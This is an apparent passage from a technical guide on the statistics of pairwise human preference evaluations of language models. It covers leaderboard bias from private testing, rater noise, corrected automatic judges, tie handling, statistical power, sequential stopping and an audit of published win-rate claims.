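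Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't separate these effects clearly, and their paper reports its results inconsistently. The gain is given as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena correctly objects that the gain depends on the spread between variants, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Under a normal distribution, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, and neither comes from data on real variants.

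Arena estimates a gain from private testing of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. Arena calls such gains minimal, though 11 points is almost three times the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

Arena also says the bias disappears as new votes arrive after release. If a score includes the votes from private testing, the bias falls in proportion to their share of the total. A 17-point bias from 1,000 early votes is still about 3.4 points after 4,000 new ones. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove this bias at once and widen the interval only from about ±9.6 to ±10.8 points. Arena can restrict scores this way, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

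In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes, but only when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The April 2026 policy covers any model tested anonymously before release. Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", but doesn't say how many that is. Readers can see that a new score may be too high, but they can't calculate by how much unless they know how many variants the company tested.

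The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replies that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The size of the bias doesn't depend on who is right, but if only some companies use private testing, the bias also distorts comparisons between companies.

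### Unequal sampling and changing prompts

Companies also differed widely in the largest share of a day's matches that any one of their models reached. In Singh and colleagues' data, this share was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. A model that appears ten times as often gets an interval roughly a third as wide, and the published intervals show this difference. Unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores by itself if the Bradley-Terry model fits, but it gives some companies more precise scores and more data from users.

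Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training three versions of a model on different amounts of it. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. The versions trained with 30% and 70% Arena data won 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena points out that a language model judged these comparisons, not people, so the experiment is weak evidence about the gain in Arena votes. But it shows that a model can improve on Arena's prompts without improving elsewhere. An Arena interval doesn't cover that difference, because it describes only votes on prompts from Arena's own visitors.

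Those prompts also change. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model keeps a score based on older prompts, and its old matches still affect the scores of its former opponents.

To see how retiring a model could affect a ranking, the researchers simulated 2,000 matches among four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. When the researchers retired one model halfway through, the final ranking differed from the ranking with all four kept in. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that retirement can change a ranking but not how often it does. New votes drawn from the same historical mix would reproduce the same ranking, so the confidence intervals don't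 account for this problem.

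## Getting more certainty from the same labelling budget

The team in the running example needs about 2,180 votes to detect a win rate of 53%. If it can't afford that many, it can try to learn more from each vote. Some ways of doing this also change what the win rate measures:

| Change | Human votes saved | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who are wrong 15% of the time instead of 25% | 49% | Skilled raters may not share users' tastes |
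| Curated prompts | Depends on the new margin | Applies only to those prompts |
| Extra votes on some types of prompt | Usually none | Biased unless the team reweights the votes |
| A language model as judge, corrected with human votes | 12% to 25% in one test | None in large samples |
| A language model as the only judge | 100% | Keeps all of the judge's bias |
| Asking how much better the answer is | Up to about 25% | Measures strength of preference, not the win rate |

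### Better raters

If the flip rate ε is the same for every pair, the number of votes needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)². Detecting a true win rate of 55% therefore takes 1,602 votes at a flip rate of 0.15, compared with 3,140 at 0.25. If votes are the only expense, a team breaks even when the better raters cost 1.96 times as much per vote.

Better raters are worth more when prompts are expensive. If a prompt costs as much as four ordinary votes, the break-even price of a better rater's vote rises to about 2.9 times the ordinary price, because the team no longer has to collect three or four votes on each prompt. But if errors fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, the same improvement in accuracy is worth only about 1.6 times the ordinary price.

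Chiang and colleagues had experts recheck Chatbot Arena votes, and the results give a rough idea of how many visitor votes one expert vote can replace. GPT-4 Turbo's margins over two weaker models were 22% and 37% larger in the experts' votes than in the visitors'. If the same proportions hold for closely matched models, one expert vote is worth between 1.5 and 1.9 visitor votes. An expert who charges three times as much would then be poor value for a team whose prompts cost nothing.

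Experts may also look for different things. Wei and Jia note that professional linguists agree with one another more than crowdworkers do when judging translations. They attribute part of the difference between the two groups' scores to the linguists' greater attention to linguistic details. A team that wants to know what ordinary users prefer can't treat expert votes as less noisy versions of users' votes.

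Clear instructions may be a cheaper way to reduce errors. Annotators in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech study agreed 94% of the time with detailed guidelines and 73% with only a short definition. If guidelines had the same effect on pairwise votes, a team would need about half as many votes. But guidelines raise agreement partly by replacing raters' own standards with the team's, so only a team that has a standard to apply can save votes this way.

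### Screening out raters

Removing careless raters saves more votes if the team does it before they vote. Suppose 10% of votes are random and raters get 20% of the rest wrong. The team needs about 2,690 votes if it counts them all, about 2,420 if it pays for the random votes and then drops them, and 2,180 if it excludes those raters from the start.

Many teams filter out careless raters by checking who disagrees with the others, which can also remove honest raters with minority tastes. Suppose 70% of raters choose the longer answer 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose the shorter answer 80% of the time. A rater from the larger group agrees with a randomly chosen rater 57% of the time, and one from the smaller group only 43%. Someone who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time, so a filter based on agreement would remove the raters who prefer shorter answers before it removed the random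 clickers.

If B writes the longer answer on 60% of prompts, this filter raises B's win rate from 52.4% to 56%. The votes needed seem to fall from about 3,400 to 545, but the smaller study no longer measures the preferences of the whole population.

Tests that don't depend on taste are safer. A team can include pairs in which one answer is plainly useless, for example because it answers a different question. With ten such pairs and a pass mark of eight, about 95% of random clickers fail, as do about 1% of careful raters who get each pair right 95% of the time. The team can also ask raters to judge some pairs twice. In the example, raters in both groups repeat their own choices 68% of the time and random clickers 50%, so this test favours neither taste. Neither test shows that a rater can tell two good answers apart.

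### Curated prompts

To support the advice to switch to curated prompts, Lee compares the same pairs of models on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. The median variance between prompts was 0.102 on Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench. For a typical pair, the variance on Arena was 1.49 times that on MT-Bench. Lee concludes that curation removes noise caused by prompts, making differences easier to detect.

The data can't show that prompts caused the difference in variance between Arena and MT-Bench. Nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote for a given pair of models, so the win rate on each of those prompts was either 0% or 100%. Arena's variance between prompts therefore includes all the disagreement between voters. Lee reports a variance within prompts of 0.000 for Arena only because a single vote can't vary. On MT-Bench, which had several votes per prompt, the variance within prompts was 0.015. Adding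 the variance between prompts to the variance within them gives about 0.081 for MT-Bench, and Arena's total is only about 1.26 times as large. The raters also differed, since MT-Bench used experts and Arena used its visitors.

Lower variance wouldn't save many votes in comparisons between close models. The variance of a single vote depends only on the win rate. Single votes would have Arena's variance of 0.102 if one model won about 88% of them, and a variance of 0.081 if it won about 91%. When two models are nearly equal, the variance is close to 0.25 on any set of prompts. With one vote per prompt, a curated set therefore saves votes only if it widens the gap between the models' win rates.

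Lee writes that margins are larger on MT-Bench, but the published figures point the other way:

| Share of pairs with a smaller margin | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.190 | 0.187 |
| 50% | 0.321 | 0.285 |

With so few pairs of models, these figures don't show that curation reduces margins either.

A team that knows where its model is strong can increase the margin by curating prompts, but the result then applies only to the kinds of prompts it chose. Suppose B wins 65% of votes on coding prompts, which make up 30% of what users ask, and 42% on everything else. A study with only coding prompts needs about 87 votes to detect B's lead, but A wins 51.1% of votes over all prompts.

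### Sharing votes among types of prompt

A team can also keep its full range of prompts and collect more votes on some types than on others. Lee proves that this can't help much in the worst case. Lee measures the difference between two models by the weighted average of the squared margins, Σwᵢδᵢ², where wᵢ is type i's share of all prompts and δᵢ is the margin on that type, and compares allocations by the probability of a false positive plus the probability of missing a real difference.

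A vote on type i provides information roughly proportional to δᵢ². In the worst case, the whole difference lies in the type with the fewest votes relative to its share of prompts. Giving one type more than its share leaves another with less, which makes the worst case worse. The best protection is proportional allocation, in which a type that makes up 30% of prompts gets 30% of the votes.

The theorem shows that the choice of allocation can change by at most a constant factor how quickly the worst-case error falls, but it doesn't give the size of that factor. It therefore doesn't rule out saving a third or half of the labelling budget, which would matter to most teams.

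Lee also describes an exception when a few prompt types account for most of the difference. The team first collects a small number of votes on every type, then uses its remaining votes on the 10% to 30% of types with the largest squared margins. The first stage takes many votes. With 20 types, Lee recommends at least about 30 votes per type, or 600 in total.

Lee tested this method by replaying existing votes. On Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as language, the two-stage method didn't improve average power and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1% over 15 pairs of models. The largest gain for any pair was 17.5 percentage points, and most pairs gained nothing. Neither method was detecting much, since a test at the 5% significance level finds a difference 5% of the time even between equal models.

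A small sample also makes it hard to tell whether a few types account for most of the difference. Under Lee's rule, the difference is concentrated if the top types' share of the total squared margin is at least 1.5 or 2 times their share of the types. Chance alone easily produces this. If two models are equally good on many types and each type gets the same number of votes, the 20% of types with the largest observed squared margins will hold about 65% of the total, more than three times their share of the types.

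The theorem also concerns whether the models differ on any type of prompt, while most teams want to know which model has the higher overall win rate. Squaring the margins in Σwᵢδᵢ² removes their signs, but the overall win rate depends on the plain average, Σwᵢδᵢ, in which opposite margins cancel. In the coding example, a test for a difference on either type needs a little over 200 votes, while detecting A's overall lead of 1.1 points takes about 16,200. If the team used the two-stage method and kept only coding prompts, it would conclude that B is better.

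Proportional allocation is still a good choice for the overall win rate because it is almost exactly the most precise allocation. The most precise allocation gives each type votes in proportion to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the win rate on that type, and the square root is nearly the same for coding prompts (0.48) and the rest (0.49). Fixing each type's share of votes in advance, instead of leaving it to chance, reduces the number of votes needed here by about 4% and still estimates the same overall win rate.

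### Correcting an automatic judge with human votes

A language model can judge thousands of pairs for much less than human raters would charge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes three ways to use one as a judge, including picking the better of two answers and scoring each answer separately. Separate scores are easier to collect for many models but may miss small differences between answers.

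Prediction-powered estimation combines many machine judgements with fewer human votes. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, use a closely related method for the win rate between two models:

1. The judge compares the two answers on every prompt.
2. People vote on a random sample of the same prompts.
3. The team calculates the judge's win rate for B on the sample and on all prompts.
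4. It subtracts α times the difference between these two figures from the human win rate.

For example, suppose the judge gives B 60% of all 20,000 prompts and 62% of the 2,000 prompts that people voted on, while people give B 53% of those 2,000. The judge's figures suggest that the sample happened to favour B slightly. If α is 0.35, the corrected win rate is 53 − 0.35 × 2, or 52.3%. The judge rates B much more highly than people do, but this bias affects both of its figures and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

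The best α is the covariance between human and machine judgements divided by the variance of the machine judgements. With that value, the variance of the estimated win rate and the number of human votes needed both fall by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and machine judgements. If the machine judge is useless, ρ and α are both close to zero, and the estimate is close to the ordinary human win rate.

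The full saving requires many more machine judgements than human votes. If the judge covers ten times as many prompts as the raters do, the team gets 90% of the saving. The raters' prompts must also be a random sample. If raters vote only on pairs that are difficult for the judge, the judge's errors on those pairs won't match its errors elsewhere, and the correction will be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues measured the saving for pairs of models with at least 100 human votes. The table gives averages over those pairs:

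| Judge | Votes saved on Chatbot Arena | Votes saved on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Skywork-8B is a reward model, a program trained to score answers as people would. The researchers fine-tuned it on human votes that excluded the model under test, so a developer could do the same before releasing a new model. If the savings matched those on Arena, the running example would need about 1,915 votes with GPT-4 or 1,640 with the fine-tuned Skywork-8B, instead of 2,180.

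### Why a perfect judge doesn't remove the need for votes

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer judges may predict votes better, but rater noise still limits the gain. A judge may identify the better answer, but it can't predict when a rater will mistakenly pick the other one. For two close models, a judge that always picks the better answer has a correlation of 1 − 2ε with the human votes. At a flip rate ε of 0.2, the correlation is 0.6, so the judge cuts the variance by at most 36% and the team still needs about 1,400 human votes.

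The same limit applies when raters disagree because of taste. The most useful prediction is then the share of people who prefer each answer, and for close models the largest possible saving is 2a − 1, where a is the agreement between raters. The limit is 64% at 82% agreement and 12% at 56% agreement. Automatic judges therefore help least in the evaluations that need the most votes. Better raters raise the limit, from 25% to 49% if the flip rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

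Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that if a leaderboard's chance of showing people a given pair of models approaches zero over time, no well-behaved method can estimate that pair's win rate with the usual precision. The proof assumes that the win rate is the same on every prompt and that voters are not unanimous.

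### Prediction-powered rankings

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) extends the correction to several models. The method estimates each model's win rate against a randomly chosen opponent, then calculates a joint confidence region for all the win rates. If every point in the region puts one model ahead of another, the method treats their order as settled. Each model then gets the range of ranks consistent with the settled orderings. In large samples, the probability that every range contains its model's true rank is at least the chosen confidence level.

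The researchers tested the method with human votes from Chatbot Arena and judgements by GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4. Its ranges were more likely to contain the ranking implied by human votes than were ranges based on the machine judgements alone. This is good evidence against relying on a model judge without correction, but it doesn't show how many human votes the method saves.

Sargent and colleagues adapted prediction-powered ranking to sites that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare. They simulated 10,000 votes on ten models and added machine judgements on another 30,000 prompts. Compared with using the votes alone, this reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 35.6% and made confidence intervals 19% narrower. The method recovered the exact ranking in 35.7% of trials instead of 28.6%.

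Real voters would probably yield smaller gains, because the simulated votes came from a reward model. It always picks the same answer from a given pair, so the simulation contains no slips or differences of taste. With voters who have a flip rate of 0.2, the squared correlation with the judge would fall to 36% of its value, and the reduction in error would be roughly 13%. That is close to the 12.2% that Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-4 with real votes.

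The simulation gives stronger evidence about validity. An earlier prediction-powered method, PPI++, assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on previous votes. Sargent and colleagues checked its 90% intervals for the gaps between all 45 pairs of models. For the worst-affected pair, the intervals never contained the true gap when the site mostly compared the five leading models, and contained it 17% of the time under a rule modelled on Arena's 2025 policy. The new method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing its pair, so a site has to record those probabilities to use it. Its intervals contained the true gap at least 87% of the time for every pair under every policy tested.

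### Relying on the judge alone

A team that uses only an automatic judge can make the chance error almost as small as it likes, but the judge's bias remains. Wei and Jia studied this trade-off in machine translation, using 1,324 pairs of systems that had both automatic scores and human ratings. They treated human ratings as unbiased but variable, and automatic scores as biased but consistent. BERTScore, which compares a translation with a human reference translation, picked the better system about as often as 600 human ratings per system did. With unlimited text to score, it would still have picked the wrong system in 8.6% of pairs, compared with 4.7% for the full human evaluations, which used between 1,312 and 5,612 ratings per system.

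The same approach worked badly for summaries. METEOR, the best of five automatic scores, was wrong about 29% of the time, and BERTScore about 34%. Human evaluations with three expert ratings on each of 100 summaries were wrong less than 5% of the time. An automatic score that works well on one task can therefore be much worse than a small human study on another.

A machine judge whose win rates are biased by b has the same typical error as about 0.25/b² human votes between close models. A bias of five percentage points is equivalent to 100 votes, and three points to about 280. To match the 2,180 votes that the team in the running example plans to collect, a judge would have to be within about one point of the human win rate. If people prefer B 53% of the time and the judge underestimates B by four points, it will put B at 49%, and more machine judgements will only make A's false lead look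 more certain.

Wei and Jia also found that BERTScore reached statistical significance on more than half of the pairs on which human ratings did not. They argue that automatic scores may be a team's only guide when systems are very similar. But significance shows only that the score would favour the same system on new text, not that people would agree.

### Asking how much better an answer is

Some studies ask raters whether an answer is slightly or much better, which can save votes if the reported strength reflects the difference in quality. Suppose perceived differences follow a normal distribution, and raters say "much better" for the largest third of them. If the team scores a slight preference as 1 and a strong one as 2, making the scores negative when the rater prefers A, it needs about 24% fewer votes than if it counts only which answer won. If raters are wrong 20% of the time, mostly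 on close pairs, the team needs about 910 votes instead of 1,200. Even an infinitely fine scale would save only 36%.

A strength scale can also make the comparison less precise. If raters choose "much better" half the time regardless of the answers, the extra variation raises the number of votes needed by 11%.

Some evidence suggests that preference strength is informative, because the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. If every change was an independent slip and B's underlying lead was the same among strong and slight preferences, giving strong votes more weight would save only about 5% of votes. The saving would be larger if B's lead came mainly from strong preferences, but the study is too small to settle either point.

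Averaging preference strengths can also change which model wins. If raters slightly prefer B on 60% of prompts and strongly prefer A on the other 40%, B wins 60% of the votes, but A has the higher average strength. The average may be the better measure for a team worried about rare, serious failures, but it gives more influence to raters who readily choose "much better".

A team can collect preference strengths and still calculate the ordinary win rate from the same votes. It should decide which of the two is its main result before it sees the votes, because choosing the more favourable one afterwards raises the risk of a false positive.

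## Reporting a result and checking someone else's

Readers can check a published win rate only if they know how the team collected and counted the votes. A report should state the following:

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Number and source of prompts | Shows which uses the result applies to and limits how precise it can be |
| Votes per prompt, and how the team combined them | Separates a win rate from a majority share |
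| Number of raters, and votes from each | Shows how much the raters' own tastes could move the result |
| Wins, losses and ties, as counts | Lets readers apply their own rule for ties |
| Agreement on shared prompts, and the options raters had | Gives an estimate of rater noise |
| Confidence interval, and the method behind it | Shows whether the interval allows for repeated raters and prompts |
| Planned number of votes, and the margin it was meant to detect | Shows whether the study could have found a difference worth knowing about |
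| Stopping rule | Determines the real rate of false positives |

Counts matter because studies treat ties differently. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) leaves ties out of the win rate and reports the tie rate separately. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) reports two win rates, one counting only outright wins and one giving partial credit for ties. It also counts a pair as a tie when raters choose opposite sides. In the running example, two raters disagree on 32% of pairs, so that rule would create many ties that no rater chose. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* lists such disagreements separately, so readers can recalculate the win rates without the rule.

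The rule for ties can change a result a lot. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company compares two of its own models on search questions. On 96 questions that ask for a comparison, the newer model won 28, lost 20 and tied 48. Its win rate is 29% of all questions, 58% of decisive ones, or 54% if a tie counts as half a win. (The arithmetic is the same whoever judges.)

A win rate reported without a tie rate may not show which model won. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI GLM-4.6*, Zhipu AI claimed that its model nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4, winning 48.6% of head-to-head comparisons. GLM-4.6 was slightly behind if the rest were all losses, but if 10% were ties, it won 54% of the decisive comparisons.

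The number of raters is just as important. As Steen and Markert point out, a study with 100 items and three judgements on each could have used three people or 300. If raters' personal win rates vary by 8 percentage points, 300 votes from three people carry about as much information as 85 independent votes. Only 26 of the 95 summarization studies they surveyed described this part of the design in full, including only 6 of the 49 that used crowdworkers.

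Reporting results separately for each group of prompts or raters can show differences that are lost in an average. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gives win rates for sets of 50 prompts written by different teams, each with a Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for proportions that works well in small samples. In one set of results, the same side won 36%, 44% and 94% of comparisons on the three teams' prompts. The average is 58%, which is at least 14 percentage points away from each team's result.

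### What studies leave out

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. Of these papers, 15% didn't give the number of items judged and 23% didn't give the number of raters. Agreement between raters was reported in 46% of the papers, and statistical measures were reported in 9%. No paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

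These percentages are approximate. The researchers checked their coders on only five papers, where the coders matched the agreed answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time. But the coders gave credit for any information, however incomplete, so the survey probably understates the problem. The survey covers academic papers, and AI companies' reports may differ.

Among papers that reported the numbers of items and raters, the median study had 170 items and three raters. If each item gave one independent, decisive vote, 170 votes would be enough to detect a win rate of about 61% with 80% power. With three raters whose personal win rates vary by 8 points, no number of votes would reliably detect a win rate below about 63%. Only 22% of the papers used pairwise comparisons, so these figures illustrate the scale of the problem but don't estimate the power of a typical paper.

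Low power was also common in the evaluations that Microsoft used to choose between translation systems. Wei and colleagues found that in nine of the ten most-tested language pairs, the median difference between systems was smaller than the minimum detectable effect, the difference above which at least 95% of comparisons were significant. Only 288 of the comparisons in those ten pairs were significant, either 21% or 26% depending on the meaning of an ambiguous column heading.

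The true picture was probably worse. Wei and colleagues sorted comparisons by their observed differences, which are partly due to chance, so they found roughly the difference at which a result becomes significant. A study whose true difference equals that threshold has only about 50% power. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 40% larger.

### "Not significant" does not mean equal

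Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 case in which Hassan and colleagues found no significant difference between machine and human translations and declared a tie. Toral and colleagues evaluated the same claim in other ways and found significant differences.

To show that two models are nearly equal, a team needs an equivalence test. It first chooses how large a difference it will ignore, for example 3 points on either side of 50%. It then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a win rate of 47% or lower and one against 53% or higher. If both are significant, the team can conclude that the win rate lies between those limits. Equivalently, it can check that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between 47% and 53%.

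If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the votes needed for 90% power are

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² / (4 × 0.03²) ≈ 3,006

The first 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and the second from the 10% chance of missing equivalence, split into 5% at each limit. If B's true win rate is 51%, still well within the limits, power with 3,006 votes falls to about 70%. With fewer than about 750 votes, the interval is wider than the range between the limits, so the test can't show equivalence even if the votes split evenly.

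Rater noise shrinks margins, so a team needs about 8,350 votes to rule out a 3-point difference in the answers themselves if the flip rate is 20%.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) shows how easily noisy ratings can be mistaken for evidence of equal quality. Raters compared a model's research proposals with proposals derived from human work, and win rates were close to 50%. The paper describes this as near-parity, though it also notes that the intervals were wide. All three raters agreed on only 6.7% to 11.7% of pairs. Three people choosing at random between two proposals and a tie would agree 11% of the time, and their win rate would be near 50% however different the proposals were. The raters could tell some proposals apart, since they agreed on 27% to 32% of pairs when the opponent was a weaker version of the system. But the near-even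 result could reflect similar quality, the raters' inability to judge quality, or both.

### Small studies exaggerate

If B's true win rate is 52% and a team collects 500 votes, the study has about 14% power. The observed win rate must reach about 54.4% to be significant, so any significant result in B's favour has a margin at least twice the true margin of 0.02. The average such result is a win rate of 55.5%, which has a margin nearly three times the true one. With 4,906 votes, which give 80% power, the average significant result exaggerates the margin by only about 12%.

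A team that uses the 55.5% win rate to choose the sample size for a follow-up makes the same mistake as one that relies on a pilot. It would collect about 640 votes, which give only 17% power if the true rate is 52%. When the follow-up fails to reach significance, the team may blame differences in raters or prompts.

The problem affects a whole field when researchers publish mainly significant results. Small published studies should then report larger differences than big ones. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in 117 comparisons from 41 papers with human ratings. Larger studies reported slightly smaller differences, but the correlation was weak (−0.07) and could easily have been due to chance. Because 69% of the studies had 100 or fewer items, there was little evidence about large ones.

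A reader can check for exaggeration by comparing the published margin with the smallest one the study could reliably detect. If a company reports a 60% win rate from 100 votes for a minor update, the result is barely significant and falls below the study's minimum detectable win rate of 64%. The true margin is probably smaller than 10 points, because minor updates rarely win by that much.

### Stopping at the first significant result

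Testing votes as they arrive and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate. If two models are equal and a team tests at the 5% level at 10 evenly spaced points during vote collection, it will declare a difference about 19% of the time. With 20 checks, the rate is about 25%. These rates are lower than the roughly 40% and 60% that independent tests would give, because successive tests share most of their votes and so tend to agree.

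Group sequential methods allow a fixed number of checks, or looks, by using stricter thresholds. The Pocock method uses the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict early on and close to 5% at the end. The table shows plans with three equally spaced looks, each with 80% power to detect a 55% win rate and a 5% false positive rate overall:

| Plan | Votes at each look | Required p-value | Average votes if B's true win rate is 55% |
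|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 785 | 0.05 | 785 |
| Pocock | 305, 610, 915 | 0.022 each time | about 640 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 266, 532, 798 | 0.0005, 0.014, 0.045 | about 670 |

The Pocock plan uses fewer votes on average when B is better, but the team must budget for 915 votes and will usually need all of them if the models are equal. In the worst case, O'Brien–Fleming needs only slightly more votes than a single test, so it suits a team with a tight budget.

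A team that wants to check its results after every vote can use always-valid p-values, which keep the false positive rate at 5% however often it checks. Wei and colleagues consider them mathematically difficult to apply and prefer a few planned checks. They also suggest stopping when a result looks hopeless, meaning its p-value is above 0.5. Stopping for this reason can't create false positives, but it lowers power, because some real differences don't show in the early votes.

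In a simulation that resampled Microsoft's ratings, three Pocock looks combined with this rule needed an average of 990 ratings per comparison to match the power of a fixed 1,200, or about 18% fewer. The real reduction may be smaller because the simulation treated observed differences as true ones. Observed differences are more spread out, and the method reduces the number of ratings most when the difference is very large or very small.

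Stopping early exaggerates the margin, even when the stopping rule is valid. Under the Pocock plan, a study that stops in B's favour after 305 votes has an observed win rate of at least 56.6%, even if the true rate is 55%. The team should therefore report when it checked the results, what threshold it used and whether it stopped early.

### Testing many pairs at once

If a team runs 20 independent tests between equally good models, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.0025, and detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,490 votes per pair instead of 785.

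Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. The team sorts its p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Both methods work when tests share models or raters. If a team is screening many models and can accept a few mistakes, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

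Comparisons on separate types of prompt also count as separate tests. The *DeepSeek-V4* report divides its comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Chinese writing by type of text. The 22 wins and 7 losses on technical texts give a p-value of about 0.008, which would pass a Bonferroni correction for six types of text but not for seven. The 27 wins and 22 losses on news reports aren't significantly different even without a correction. The result for ordinary reports, 350 wins to 162, would pass any reasonable correction if those comparisons were independent.

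A reader can correct only for the tests that a company discloses. If the company compared its model with ten rivals and published the three best results, a correction for three tests would be too weak.

### Auditing a published claim

*GLM-4.5* (2025), Z.ai's report on its model of the same name, includes a test on 52 programming tasks. Human experts gave each model a standard first prompt, then guided it over several rounds until it finished the task or failed. Z.ai reports that GLM-4.5 won 53.9% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 80.8% against Qwen3-Coder, both open models, and 40.4% against Claude Sonnet 4. It describes these results as strong against the open models and competitive with Claude.

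The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so a reader can recover the counts and leave out the ties. If each task is an independent result, the 95% Wilson intervals are:

| Opponent | Wins, ties, losses | Win rate without ties | 95% interval | Minimum detectable win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 28, 9, 15 | 65% | 50% to 78% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21, 5, 26 | 45% | 31% to 59% | 70% |
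| Qwen3-Coder | 42, 4, 6 | 88% | 75% to 94% | 70% |

The lead over Qwen3-Coder is clear, but the lead over Kimi K2 is borderline and depends on the method. For Kimi K2, the Wilson interval starts at 50.2%, just above even, while an exact binomial interval starts at 49.1% and the exact test has a p-value of 0.066. Correcting for three comparisons would make that lead non-significant under either method.

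The Claude result is compatible with GLM-4.5 winning fewer than a third of decisive tasks or more than half. An equivalence test on these counts could show only that the win rate is within about 18 percentage points of 50%. "Competitive" is vague enough to fit that range, but the data don't show that the two models are equally good.

These intervals ignore any correlation between tasks tested by the same expert. The report omits the number of experts, so the next table assumes four, with 13 tasks each. It uses two values for the correlation between results from one expert. A correlation of 0.026 corresponds to personal win rates that vary by 8 points, as in the earlier example, and 0.10 corresponds to about 16 points, near the top of the range for the students who judged short stories.

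| Opponent | Interval, correlation 0.026 | Interval, correlation 0.10 | Minimum detectable win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 48% to 79% | 44% to 81% | 74% or 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30% to 60% | 27% to 64% | 73% or 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73% to 95% | 68% to 96% | 73% or 79% |

The lead over Kimi K2 is no longer significant even at the lower correlation, but the lead over Qwen3-Coder remains significant at both. The intervals would be even wider if the correlation had to be estimated from only four experts.

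Taste probably matters less here than in fiction, because Z.ai set the criteria for completing each task in advance. But the experts also wrote the follow-up instructions. An expert whose way of working suits GLM-4.5 could help it on every task, which would make the outcomes correlated even if everyone agreed on what counts as success.

Several other questions have no answer in the report's account of the test:

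- It doesn't say whether the experts knew which model they were using. An expert who knew could have tried harder with one model.
- It gives no agreement rate, so a reader can't estimate how often another expert would have reached a different result.
- It doesn't say how many wins came from completing a task that the other model failed. Z.ai broke ties on completion by reliability and efficiency, including the number of tokens used, so a win may mean that both models succeeded and GLM-4.5 did so more cheaply.
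- It doesn't say how Z.ai arrived at 52 tasks, or whether it looked at the results before deciding to stop.

Z.ai has published the task descriptions and records of all the runs, so others could partly fill the second and third gaps. Other experts could judge the same records and measure how often they agree. Testing how each model would have done with a different person giving the instructions would take new runs.
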